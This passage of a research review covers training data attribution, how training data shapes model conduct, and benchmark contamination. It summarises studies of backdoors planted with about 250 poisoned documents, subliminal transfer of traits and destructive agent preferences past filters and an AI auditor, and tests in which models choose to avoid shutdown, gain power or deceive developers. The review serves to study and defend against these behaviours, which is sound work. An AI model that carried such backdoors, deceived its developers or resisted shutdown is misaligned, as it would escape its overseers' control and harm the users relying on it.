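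The researchers removed the factor and scored each document only by its most influential tokens. The share of correct documents found then rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Removing the factor also helped in a test on a different set of facts, in which the researchers deleted the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 8% with the original scores and by 40% with the corrected ones.

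### Do influence scores find the data that taught a behavior?

Sindlinger and colleagues (November 2026) combined removal and retrieval in a controlled experiment on pretraining data. They trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and studied four points of English grammar, as well as facts about the world. For each grammar point or fact, they removed the sentences that contained it, trained a second model on the rest, and kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. This confirmed that the removed sentences, as a group, taught the behavior. They then tested whether influence scores identified those sentences.

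Filtering usually worked on the grammar tests, which used pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, the largest model's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Facts were much harder to remove. Deleting the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. Only 52 facts in one corpus and 261 in the other passed the retraining check. Some deletions even raised accuracy, since removing sentences about Warsaw stopped the model from giving it as the capital of other countries.

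On average, the scores were higher for the removed sentences than for the rest of the corpus in most tests. The rankings were less reliable. The researchers looked at the ten training sentences with the largest difference in influence between the right and the wrong version of a test sentence. At best, the share that came from the removed group was:

- 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars"
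- 51% for questions with restricted word order and for words such as "anymore"
- 30% for "himself" and "herself", where BM25 scored 100%
- 35% for facts in a general corpus and 26% for facts in Wikipedia

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. For "anymore" and "himself", the ranking also required comparing the sentence with an incorrect version. An auditor who starts from a model's actual output often has no incorrect version to compare.

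Many of the other sentences in the top ten were related to the test. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to match "himself" to "boy". It is unclear whether such sentences contributed, because the data used to retrain the model still included them. William Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility on 15 points of grammar in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, deleting the most influential sentences outside the filter lowered accuracy more than deleting the same number at random. Some apparent errors may therefore be correct attributions, at least for grammar.

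The results for facts are weaker. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, and 66% mentioned just one. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22%, partly overlapping with these groups. The researchers blame a step that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text. An auditor who used such a list to explain why a model knows a laboratory technique would mostly find sentences that mention the right organism but not the technique.

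The study used one random seed and scored a sample of the corpus, so a different run might change the percentages. Its largest models are also tiny by current standards.

### Attribution compared with simpler tools

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the scores identify a known cause. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scores are useful in practice by comparing them with simpler tools on three tasks. No method was best on all three. For choosing pretraining data, a classifier that rates texts by educational value slightly outperformed gradient similarity in both comparisons. The classifier added about 7% to the computation, while gradient similarity multiplied it by 11.

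In the second task, the researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and asked each method to find them. They then added similar-looking safe examples, in which the model refuses a harmful request. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score of LESS, a gradient-based method, fell from 0.63 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect. The score of WildGuard, an ordinary safety classifier, hardly changed, going from 0.83 to 0.82. The attribution methods had flagged many of the refusals because their style resembled that of the unsafe examples. Despite these false positives, removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest made retrained models safer, so its rankings had identified some examples that contributed to the unsafe behavior.

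Attribution did better at tracing facts once the researchers changed names in the training documents, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that shared words were no longer enough. In the 8-billion-parameter model, gradient similarity found 63% of the supporting documents among its top 50 results, compared with 31% for BM25. Comparing the model's internal representations, which involves no gradients, also found 63%. Part of BM25's success in earlier studies therefore came from tests in which the right document repeated the question's words.

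### Deleting examples and rewriting them

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores on a broader behavior, the tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, ranked the training examples with a version of K-FAC and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. Then they retrained each model after deleting the selected examples, counting them twice, or replacing only their answers.

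Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and did not reliably work better than doing the same to random examples. Changing the weight by other amounts didn't help. Rewriting the answers had much larger effects. The models declined more often when the new answers declined the questions, and less often when the new answers attempted them. Both effects were substantially stronger than those of rewriting random examples.

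Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can identify good places to intervene even when reweighting the same examples achieves little. That is useful to a developer who wants to change a model, but it doesn't support the claim that the original examples caused the behavior. Rewriting the answer to a question adds new information to the training data, which can change the model even if the old answer taught it nothing. The relevant test of the causal claim is to delete the examples, and in this experiment the scores mostly failed that test. One possible reason is that many examples teach a model when to decline, so the remaining ones made up for those removed.

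### Attribution in reinforcement learning

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution on a behavior planted during reinforcement learning, where the training examples are the model's own responses, called rollouts. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first from a few written examples and then from a bonus given to some rollouts containing the answer. The rewarded rollouts were known to cause the behavior because, in a closely matched earlier setup, removing them and retraining lowered its rate by 15 to 35 percentage points across three seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing.

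The attribution methods picked out the rewarded rollouts at more than four times the rate of chance, but they did so by identifying the steps at which the model learned something. A control that ranked training steps only by the size of their gradients, with no information about the behavior, did about as well and beat the best method on two of the three seeds. Training compared several responses to the same prompt and updated the model only when their rewards differed. The planted bonus created such differences, and therefore large gradients. When Nautiyal looked only at the early steps in which training had occurred, every method was close to chance.

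Nautiyal then scored individual responses and corrected for fluency, since a model that has learned the behavior assigns high probability to responses containing it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the main method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on the three seeds. With newly generated responses from the second model, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance. Someone who ran the test only once could have reported either a success or a failure. Only the gradients of the trigger tokens gave a consistent signal, which fits the finding of Yu and colleagues that averaging over a long text obscures the evidence.

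### When methods disagree

An auditor with no planted cause to check against may want to know whether different methods agree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Agreement was moderate between methods that used the same kind of information and low between those that used different kinds. Gradient-based and embedding-based rankings were almost uncorrelated. The pattern was similar across model families and sizes, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model.

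Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Some pairs of methods did well on this test even though their overall rankings hardly correlated, and the researchers suggest that one could stand in for the other in some applications. The test is too lenient for an audit because it fits a separate weight for every query, and the weight can be negative. A method that put the documents in exactly the reverse order would get a perfect score, even though its ranking would support the opposite conclusion about which documents caused an output.

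The two researchers warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make, even after other methods had given negative results. In a dispute over the virus manual, its publisher could present a word-based ranking that puts the manual at the top, while the developer presents a gradient-based ranking that puts it far down. Both could be honest reports of what the software produced. A court or regulator could make such selective reporting harder by requiring each side to name its method, queries and group of documents before computing any scores, and to disclose every method it tried. It could also ask for a removal test, on a smaller model if retraining the real one is too expensive.

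## Training experiments on how data shapes conduct

Several research groups have retrained models to test how data influences a model's conduct, such as whether it would resist shutdown or give reckless advice. In most of their experiments, checking whether the data was in the training set, or whether the model had memorized it, would have revealed little about its effect on conduct.

### Text about AI in the pretraining data

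*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on text about AI affects how a model behaves when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant. The researchers trained four models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. The first model was trained on an ordinary mixture of web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, along with fiction about hostile machines, and replaced it with other text from the same corpus. The other two were trained on the ordinary mixture plus synthetic articles, stories and lectures, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The AI systems act well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

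The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. One of the actions was misaligned and would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or deceive its developers. The researchers had written synthetic documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and none for the other 1,503.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
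|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second column of results matters more because it covers questions the documents did not address. Each question in the first group had about 2,800 matching documents of each kind, so a model could have done well by learning what to answer in that situation. The documents about aligned AI also changed answers to the questions they did not cover, but the documents about misaligned AI did not, which makes the evidence that they cause general harm much weaker.

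All four models then went through the same post-training, which included conversations and comparisons of good and bad answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with aligned documents 9%, a gap of 25 points, compared with 36 before post-training.

Post-training also reversed one of the results, so that the model trained on stories of misaligned AI now made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. An auditor who searched this model's corpus would have found billions of tokens about misaligned AI and probably predicted the opposite result. An extraction test could have shown which stories the model can reproduce, but not which actions it would choose.

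Timing also mattered. Adding aligned documents only at the very end of pretraining, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout training. A record of when the model processed a document can therefore be as useful to an auditor as a count of its copies.

The researchers did only one training run per mixture because each took about 20,000 processor-hours. Their error bars cover different wordings of the questions but not chance differences between runs. The fall from 45% to 9% is very unlikely to be chance, but the rise from 45% to 51% might be. The models also only chose between two written options, which is quite different from taking an action.

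### Backdoors from a few hundred documents

The aligned documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens, but far less data can be enough to teach a simple behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. Their backdoor made a model produce gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch, varying the number of planted documents, the amount of clean text and the size of the model (600 million to 13 billion parameters) while keeping the intended behavior the same.

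Planting 250 documents was enough for the backdoor to work at every model size, but planting 100 was not. The largest models needed about the same number of planted documents as the smallest, although they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of planted examples needed.

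For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If all documents were about the same length, an auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding any of the 250. A targeted search would find them easily, but only if the auditor already knew the trigger. The model would appear normal in extraction tests and ordinary safety tests as long as no prompt contained the trigger.

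As with the duplicated virus manual, the documents influence the model as a group. Removing one document would almost certainly leave the backdoor in place, while removing 150 would probably prevent it.

Further training on clean text gradually weakened a related backdoor that switched the model's language. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents would compromise a finished chatbot. The experiment also tested very simple behaviors, and more complex ones may need more data.

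### Subliminal learning

Planted documents contain a trigger that someone could in principle find. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that has no visible connection with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, follow the original design closely:

1. Give a model a standing instruction to love a certain animal, such as owls. This model is the teacher.
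2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction, on the lists. This copy is the student.
4. Ask the student for its favorite animal and compare its answers with those of the original model.

The student names the teacher's animal much more often than the original model does. Lists from a teacher without the instruction serve as a control, since the prompts and training are otherwise the same. Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 lists per animal, and students based on Llama 3.1 8B named the teacher's animal almost every time.

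Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that began training from different random weights. An invented model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why a shared start matters. Its preference for owls is *a*, the number it writes is *b* + 0.1*a*, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises *a* to 1, which changes its number to 0.1. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and is trained to write 0.1. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the number, so a step that raises *b* by 0.1 also raises *a* by 0.01. This slightly increases the student's preference for owls, though its only training data was a number. If the student's number were instead *b* − 0.1*a*, the same training would lower *a*.

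Cloud and colleagues proved a general version. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, *J* the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight, and η the learning rate. For a squared-error loss and a small Δ, one step toward the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by about η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and Δ is

Δᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖²

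which is never negative. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, a small enough step on any of the teacher's outputs therefore moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the text is about. The theorem covers a single step and does not establish how much of a particular trait the student will acquire.

A shared start helps a great deal but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, paired small teacher and student models that differed in their initial weights, training data, size or architecture. The table gives some of their results for number lists. The middle column shows the share of students whose preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than any control student's. The last column shows those students' median increase in the probability of naming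 that animal.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these effects were statistically clear, but the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Transfer was more consistent when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for every next token instead of on finished number lists. With this method, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers increasingly use this kind of training, so this result may matter more in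 practice than the one with number lists.

### How number lists carry a trait

The explanations proposed in 2026 only partly agree. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Excluding those positions from training removed most of the transfer. Blank and colleagues found that the teacher's instruction works much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the network's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector.

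Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the link between owls and numbers might come from meaning, as when a model that loves cats writes more nines because cats have nine lives, or from accidental connections in the weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links and create more accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B, which supports the accidental explanation. But when teachers had received a written instruction, their students showed no sign of having learned a steering vector, which conflicts with the account by Blank and colleagues.

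Tang and colleagues found a simpler signal in small models. They replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at random, keeping only how often the teacher had used each number first. These lists preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models with 160 million parameters, but only 5–36% in OLMo models with about a billion. Earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect. How much number frequencies and order each contribute probably varies between models. Accidental connections are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since models with different starting weights should not share them.

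### Why a corpus search would miss the trait

Searching the student's training data for "owl" would find nothing, because the filter removed everything except numbers and separators. Searching by meaning would fail too. Cloud and colleagues gave the data to other language models, which could not identify the trait. An auditor could confirm that a particular list was present, or even extract it from the student, without discovering its connection to owls. A perfect attribution method would rank the lists highest, but reading them would not explain that connection.

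Records of where the data came from would be more useful. If they show that a certain model wrote the lists, the auditor can examine that model, which is another reason to count derivation as a form of presence. Even then, testing only for the teacher's own trait can miss other effects. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on one teacher's data changed the student's preference for each of 30 related options. In 75% of 900 cases, another option gained more than the teacher's favorite. For example, data from a teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

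The same difficulty arises with more dangerous behavior. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models trained on filtered records of an AI agent's work acquired its preference for destructive actions. An AI auditor then checked the 1,200 records and removed one. Average transfer across three runs rose from 35.5% to 41.8%. The rise is probably noise, since one student went from 8.8% to 27.8% after the removal, but the extra filtering clearly did not stop the transfer.

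Egan and colleagues search the weights for the hidden trait instead. They fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and record how each changes the weights. The datasets teach different skills, but the trait should change the weights in nearly the same way in each copy. The method divides the average change by its variation across datasets to find the most consistent direction. Exaggerating that direction made the model mention the teacher's favorite animal in unrelated answers, so the researchers could identify the trait without knowing it in advance. The method needs several datasets from one teacher and access to the weights, and it returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait. The researchers tested it only on animal preferences.

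### Tracing emergent misalignment to training examples

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A corpus search would find the examples because their errors are visible in the text, but establishing which examples caused the broader change is harder.

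*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) adapts influence functions to measure how training examples affect a trait such as "evil". Scores based on the loss for one answer can favor examples that merely share its words, so the method instead estimates how each example affects the network's activity along a direction associated with the trait. The researchers fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mixtures of good and bad examples, removed the highest-ranked examples and trained again. The models became less "evil" by a judge model's score, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions in every setting. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make a model worse than training on all of them. A shortcut that skips the gradients was 20 times faster but sometimes failed when the bad examples were mistakes in arithmetic problems.

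Half of the examples in those mixtures were harmless, so a method could do well just by telling good from bad. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, removed that possibility by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on bad career advice alone. About 45% of its answers to test questions were then misaligned. Each change to the data removed 20% of the examples, and the researchers averaged 12 training runs per change:

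- Removing the most influential examples lowered the rate to about 40%.
- Removing random examples barely changed it.
- Removing the least influential examples raised it to almost 55%.

The scores therefore predicted the effects of removal, even though all the advice was bad. They also depended on the model. Scores from Qwen and Llama models worked less well for choosing what to remove from OLMo's data, and on some datasets the rankings from different models were negatively correlated. An auditor therefore can't safely use one model's ranking to explain another's behavior.

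Even the best selection left most of the misalignment in place. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) shows how much the remaining examples can make up for those removed. Epifano fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,849 bad medical answers and as many harmless conversations. Some versions of the data omitted a random quarter or half of the bad answers, and others replaced them with correct ones. The number of training steps stayed the same.

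| Change to the bad answers | Misaligned answers after changing a quarter | After changing half |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 26.8% | 26.3% |
| Replaced with correct answers | 19.5% | 14.1% |

With the data unchanged, the rate was 28.5%, compared with less than 1% in the original model. Together, the bad answers therefore account for nearly all of the misalignment, yet deleting half of them lowered the rate by only about two percentage points. Replacing them with good answers reduced misalignment much more, as in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, but the good answers may account for part of that effect.

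Excluding individual words from the training loss can reduce misalignment more than removing whole examples. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) estimated which words in the training answers were responsible for the misalignment and excluded them from the loss, so the model still read those words but was not trained to produce them. Emergent misalignment fell by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model, while excluding an equal number of random words changed nothing. In the Llama model, the words identified had more to do with how confident the bad advice sounded than with its medical content. The effect may be larger partly because the method can exclude words from every bad answer, so that none is left intact to train the same behavior.

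The fine-tuning data may also be only part of the cause. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced the internal features behind the behavior to stories of villains and domination in a public pretraining corpus, then fine-tuned models on those stories to test whether the stories cause misalignment. The study used a public corpus because the models' developers had not disclosed their own data. It can therefore support claims about the effects of such stories, but it cannot show that the stories were in those models' training data.

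### From small experiments to deployed models

In most of these experiments, the researchers added the data that caused the behavior themselves, and results can differ with real training data. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Epifano describes, used attribution to find the examples behind seven behaviors that OLMo 3 acquired in its actual fine-tuning. For six of the seven, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing random ones. The same methods did remove emergent misalignment from a model trained on an artificial mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary chat. Lee and colleagues suspect that the real fine-tuning brought out behaviors the model had already learned in pretraining, in which case no small set of fine-tuning examples would be responsible.

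An experiment on real data gave more encouraging evidence. Kowal and colleagues ranked conversations in OpenAssistant, a public collection written by volunteers, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the 5% that looked safest. It followed instructions as well as a model trained on the whole collection, and its "evil" score was 0.8 instead of 2.3 on a scale of 100. Both scores are so low that the benefit is hard to judge.

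Small details of the data can also change how far a behavior spreads. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with the final answer in a box. The model then boxed 10% of its answers to other kinds of questions. When each training answer also stated that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 95%. When the added sentence was neutral and did not mention boxes, it still boxed 63%, and the researchers have no explanation for this. If one irrelevant sentence can matter that much, an estimate from one dataset may not hold for a nearly identical one.

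Earlier training also matters. In the artificial tasks of *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), more bad examples in pretraining made later misalignment spread further on hard tasks but had little effect on easy ones. De la Fuente and Conmy found that later, harmless fine-tuning could erase trained alignment behavior in a 32-billion-parameter model without reducing its abilities. A result measured partway through development may therefore not describe the released model.

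A model can also retain a behavior that standard tests no longer detect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined OpenAI models fine-tuned first on insecure code and then on harmless conversations. More training on harmless conversations lowered their misalignment on the standard questions, but they still gave misaligned answers when the prompt set up a coding task like those in the insecure-code data. An auditor who retrains a model without suspect data should therefore also test both the original and retrained models with prompts that resemble that data.

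## Benchmark contamination: from leaked questions to inflated scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that developers use to compare models. Contamination means that some of its questions or answers were in a model's training data. An auditor who suspects contamination can claim that a question leaked (presence), that the model can recite the answer (memorization), or that the leak raised the score (influence). The score is misleading only if the third claim is true. Tests based on the order of the questions can show that a benchmark file leaked, and extraction can show what the model memorized. To measure the effect on the score, researchers have to compare the model's performance on leaked questions with its performance on similar ones that did not leak.

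### Planting questions in pretraining data

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, made that comparison by deliberately contaminating training data. They pooled questions from seven well-known benchmarks and kept 10,000 of them out of training. They inserted the others at random points in ordinary web text, repeating each between 4 and 144 times, and trained models from scratch. They first had to remove near-duplicates, because every benchmark contained questions that repeated each other or gave away each other's answers.

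The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 81% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 93% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 92% | 95% |

Four copies of the questions added about 16 points to the largest model's accuracy. Bordt and colleagues estimate that even one copy could add 3 points for the 774-million-parameter model, although one copy of 10,000 questions would make up only about 0.003% of the training data.

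More training data reduced the effect. With 12 copies of each question, the smallest model gained 18 points when it trained on 40 tokens per parameter. At 300 tokens per parameter, its accuracy did not differ significantly between the leaked questions and the others. The second case is more realistic, because many recent models train on at least 200 tokens per parameter.

To find out why, the researchers inserted all the copies in one early stretch of training and continued with clean text. The model's advantage on the leaked questions peaked at the end of that stretch and then faded. After training on another 100 tokens per parameter, even 144 copies had no measurable effect on accuracy. But some of the advantage remained when the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of new text.

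Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard feature of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, the share of an update that remains after *t* further steps is

(1 − ηλ)ᵗ

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of a training update remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot leaked questions even faster than this calculation predicts. Bordt and colleagues infer that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data. This is an extrapolation, because early data also affects the course of later training and they lacked the resources to test a model of that size.

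One experiment added four benchmarks to OLMo 7B's data partway through pretraining, with four copies of each question. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Accuracy on two of the benchmarks no longer differed significantly from the clean model's, and on the other two it was still about 2 points higher.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the contamination test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model as one of ten experiments in a single training run. They found negligible interference between the experiments. The model trained on about 140 tokens per parameter. Four copies of a question raised accuracy on it by about 1 point, but 144 copies still raised it by 19 points.

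This is consistent with the finding that a model can forget 144 copies. In that experiment, all the copies came early. Here they were spread over the whole run, so the model was still training on leaked questions near the end. Bordt and colleagues had also found that evenly spaced copies inflate scores more than copies bunched at any one point, including the end. An auditor who finds a benchmark question in a pretraining corpus therefore can't estimate its effect on the score without knowing how often the model trained on it, when, and how much new text followed.

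### Leaks during fine-tuning

A question that leaks during fine-tuning is usually followed by less new training text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, studied such leaks in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on clean data mixed with half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, each question paired with a full solution written by a stronger model. They then trained some versions further with reinforcement learning on clean problems.

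| Training | Average score | AUC of the loss test |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.2% | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | 38.4% | – |
| Fine-tuning with leaked questions | 47.2% | 0.75 |
| Clean fine-tuning, then clean reinforcement learning | 40.5% | – |
| Fine-tuning with leaked questions, then clean reinforcement learning | 45.6% | 0.61 |

Fine-tuning without leaked questions raised the score by about 11 points, and including the leaked questions added almost 9 more. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated model still scored 5 points higher than the clean model given the same training. Wang and colleagues report a gap of 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated model after reinforcement learning with the clean model before it.

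Reinforcement learning removed much more of the evidence of contamination than of the score inflation. The loss test's AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.61, and after a longer run of 156 steps it was close to chance (0.5). The likelihood ratio attack's AUC was higher but also fell, from 0.89 to 0.80.

Wang and colleagues trace the weakened evidence of the leak to clipping, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning that limits how far one update can change the model. They theorize that clipping affects leaked and unseen questions differently, so that the model's losses on the two groups converge. When they switched clipping off, the AUC of the loss test fell by 2 points instead of 14. Forgetting does not explain the weakened evidence, since most of the score inflation remained and further fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the leak. A developer following a normal training recipe could therefore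 hide contamination unintentionally.

Contamination was even harder to detect when it happened at the end of training. Wang and colleagues took four finished reasoning models and fine-tuned them only on leaked questions with worked solutions. Average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points, depending on the model, while the AUC of the likelihood ratio attack was between 0.52 and 0.66. Fine-tuning raised the models' confidence on unseen questions of the same kind about as much as on the leaked ones, so the attack had little difference to detect.

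Some of the gain may be real improvement rather than inflation, because a model that has learned a method from worked solutions may be better at similar problems. To separate the two, one could compare the gain on the leaked half of each benchmark with the gain on the other half, as Bordt and colleagues did for pretraining.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

Outside such experiments, nobody controls which questions leak. The best-documented dispute concerns SWE-bench Verified, 500 programming problems from public software projects. For each problem, the model receives a bug report or feature request and the project's code from before the fix. It writes a change to the code, and hidden tests check the result. The original programmers' fix, called the gold patch, is public, and later versions of the software generally contain it.

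OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many of the tests are faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests require a function name that the problem never mentions, and others check for fixes to bugs that the description leaves out.

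The other reason is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) on every problem over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the gold patch and could change its approach between turns, and another model checked that it had not revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced the gold patch, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems.

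OpenAI published one example per model, and they are not equally convincing:

- **GPT-5.2** produced the gold patch for a problem about an unnecessary database query when the username is missing. The new code is a two-line check for a missing username or password. The prompt had already described the bug, so a good programmer might have guessed most of it.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted four lines of code and the comment above them word for word. But these are the lines that the gold patch deletes. A model taking the test receives them anyway, as part of the project's code.
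- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the problem's identification number and returned the corrected pattern for valid usernames, with the file and line numbers. This is hard to explain without memorization.

OpenAI did not report how many problems each model could reproduce from memory, or how often the same procedure succeeds on problems published after a model's training. The examples still show that some of the benchmark's content was in the training data and that the models had memorized some of it.

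The claim that this raised scores rests on different evidence. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, which involves the software Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. While working on the problem, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter might have been added around Django 4.1 and that hidden tests would check the new behavior. Because the remembered detail appears in the model's reasoning on the problem itself, it is much better evidence of influence than a recitation in a separate conversation. But the detail could have come from Django's public release notes, so the model may never have trained on the benchmark's version of the problem.

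A simple calculation supports OpenAI's suspicion. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If passing them required remembering the answers, a model that had not memorized them could score at most 84%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, so it failed only about 30 problems and must have passed at least 51 of the flawed ones. It may have remembered the missing details, or guessed them from each project's usual naming conventions, which is a useful skill for a programmer.

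OpenAI's evidence does not establish its conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training. OpenAI would need to show that models do better on problems they were exposed to than on equally hard problems they were not exposed to, and the post contains no such comparison.

### Anthropic's filter for memorized problems

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reaches a different conclusion. Anthropic agrees that problems from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro can appear in training data, and it found signs of memorization on all three benchmarks. It then asked whether memorization explains why Mythos Preview scored so much higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

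The method works as follows:

1. A Claude model compares every patch that any of the tested models wrote with the gold patch and estimates the probability that the model had memorized it. It looks for copied code where other solutions were possible, or for distinctive comments, and ignores similarities that any competent solution would share.
2. A simpler program also flags patches that copy many of the gold patch's comments.
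3. Each problem receives the highest probability found in any attempt by any model.
4. Anthropic removes all problems above a threshold, computes every model's score on the rest, and repeats this for thresholds across the whole range.

Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every threshold. Before filtering, it led Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on Verified, 9.5 on Multilingual and 24.4 on Pro. At a threshold of 0.7, which Anthropic chose to be strict, the filter removed 8–15% of each benchmark, and the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement.

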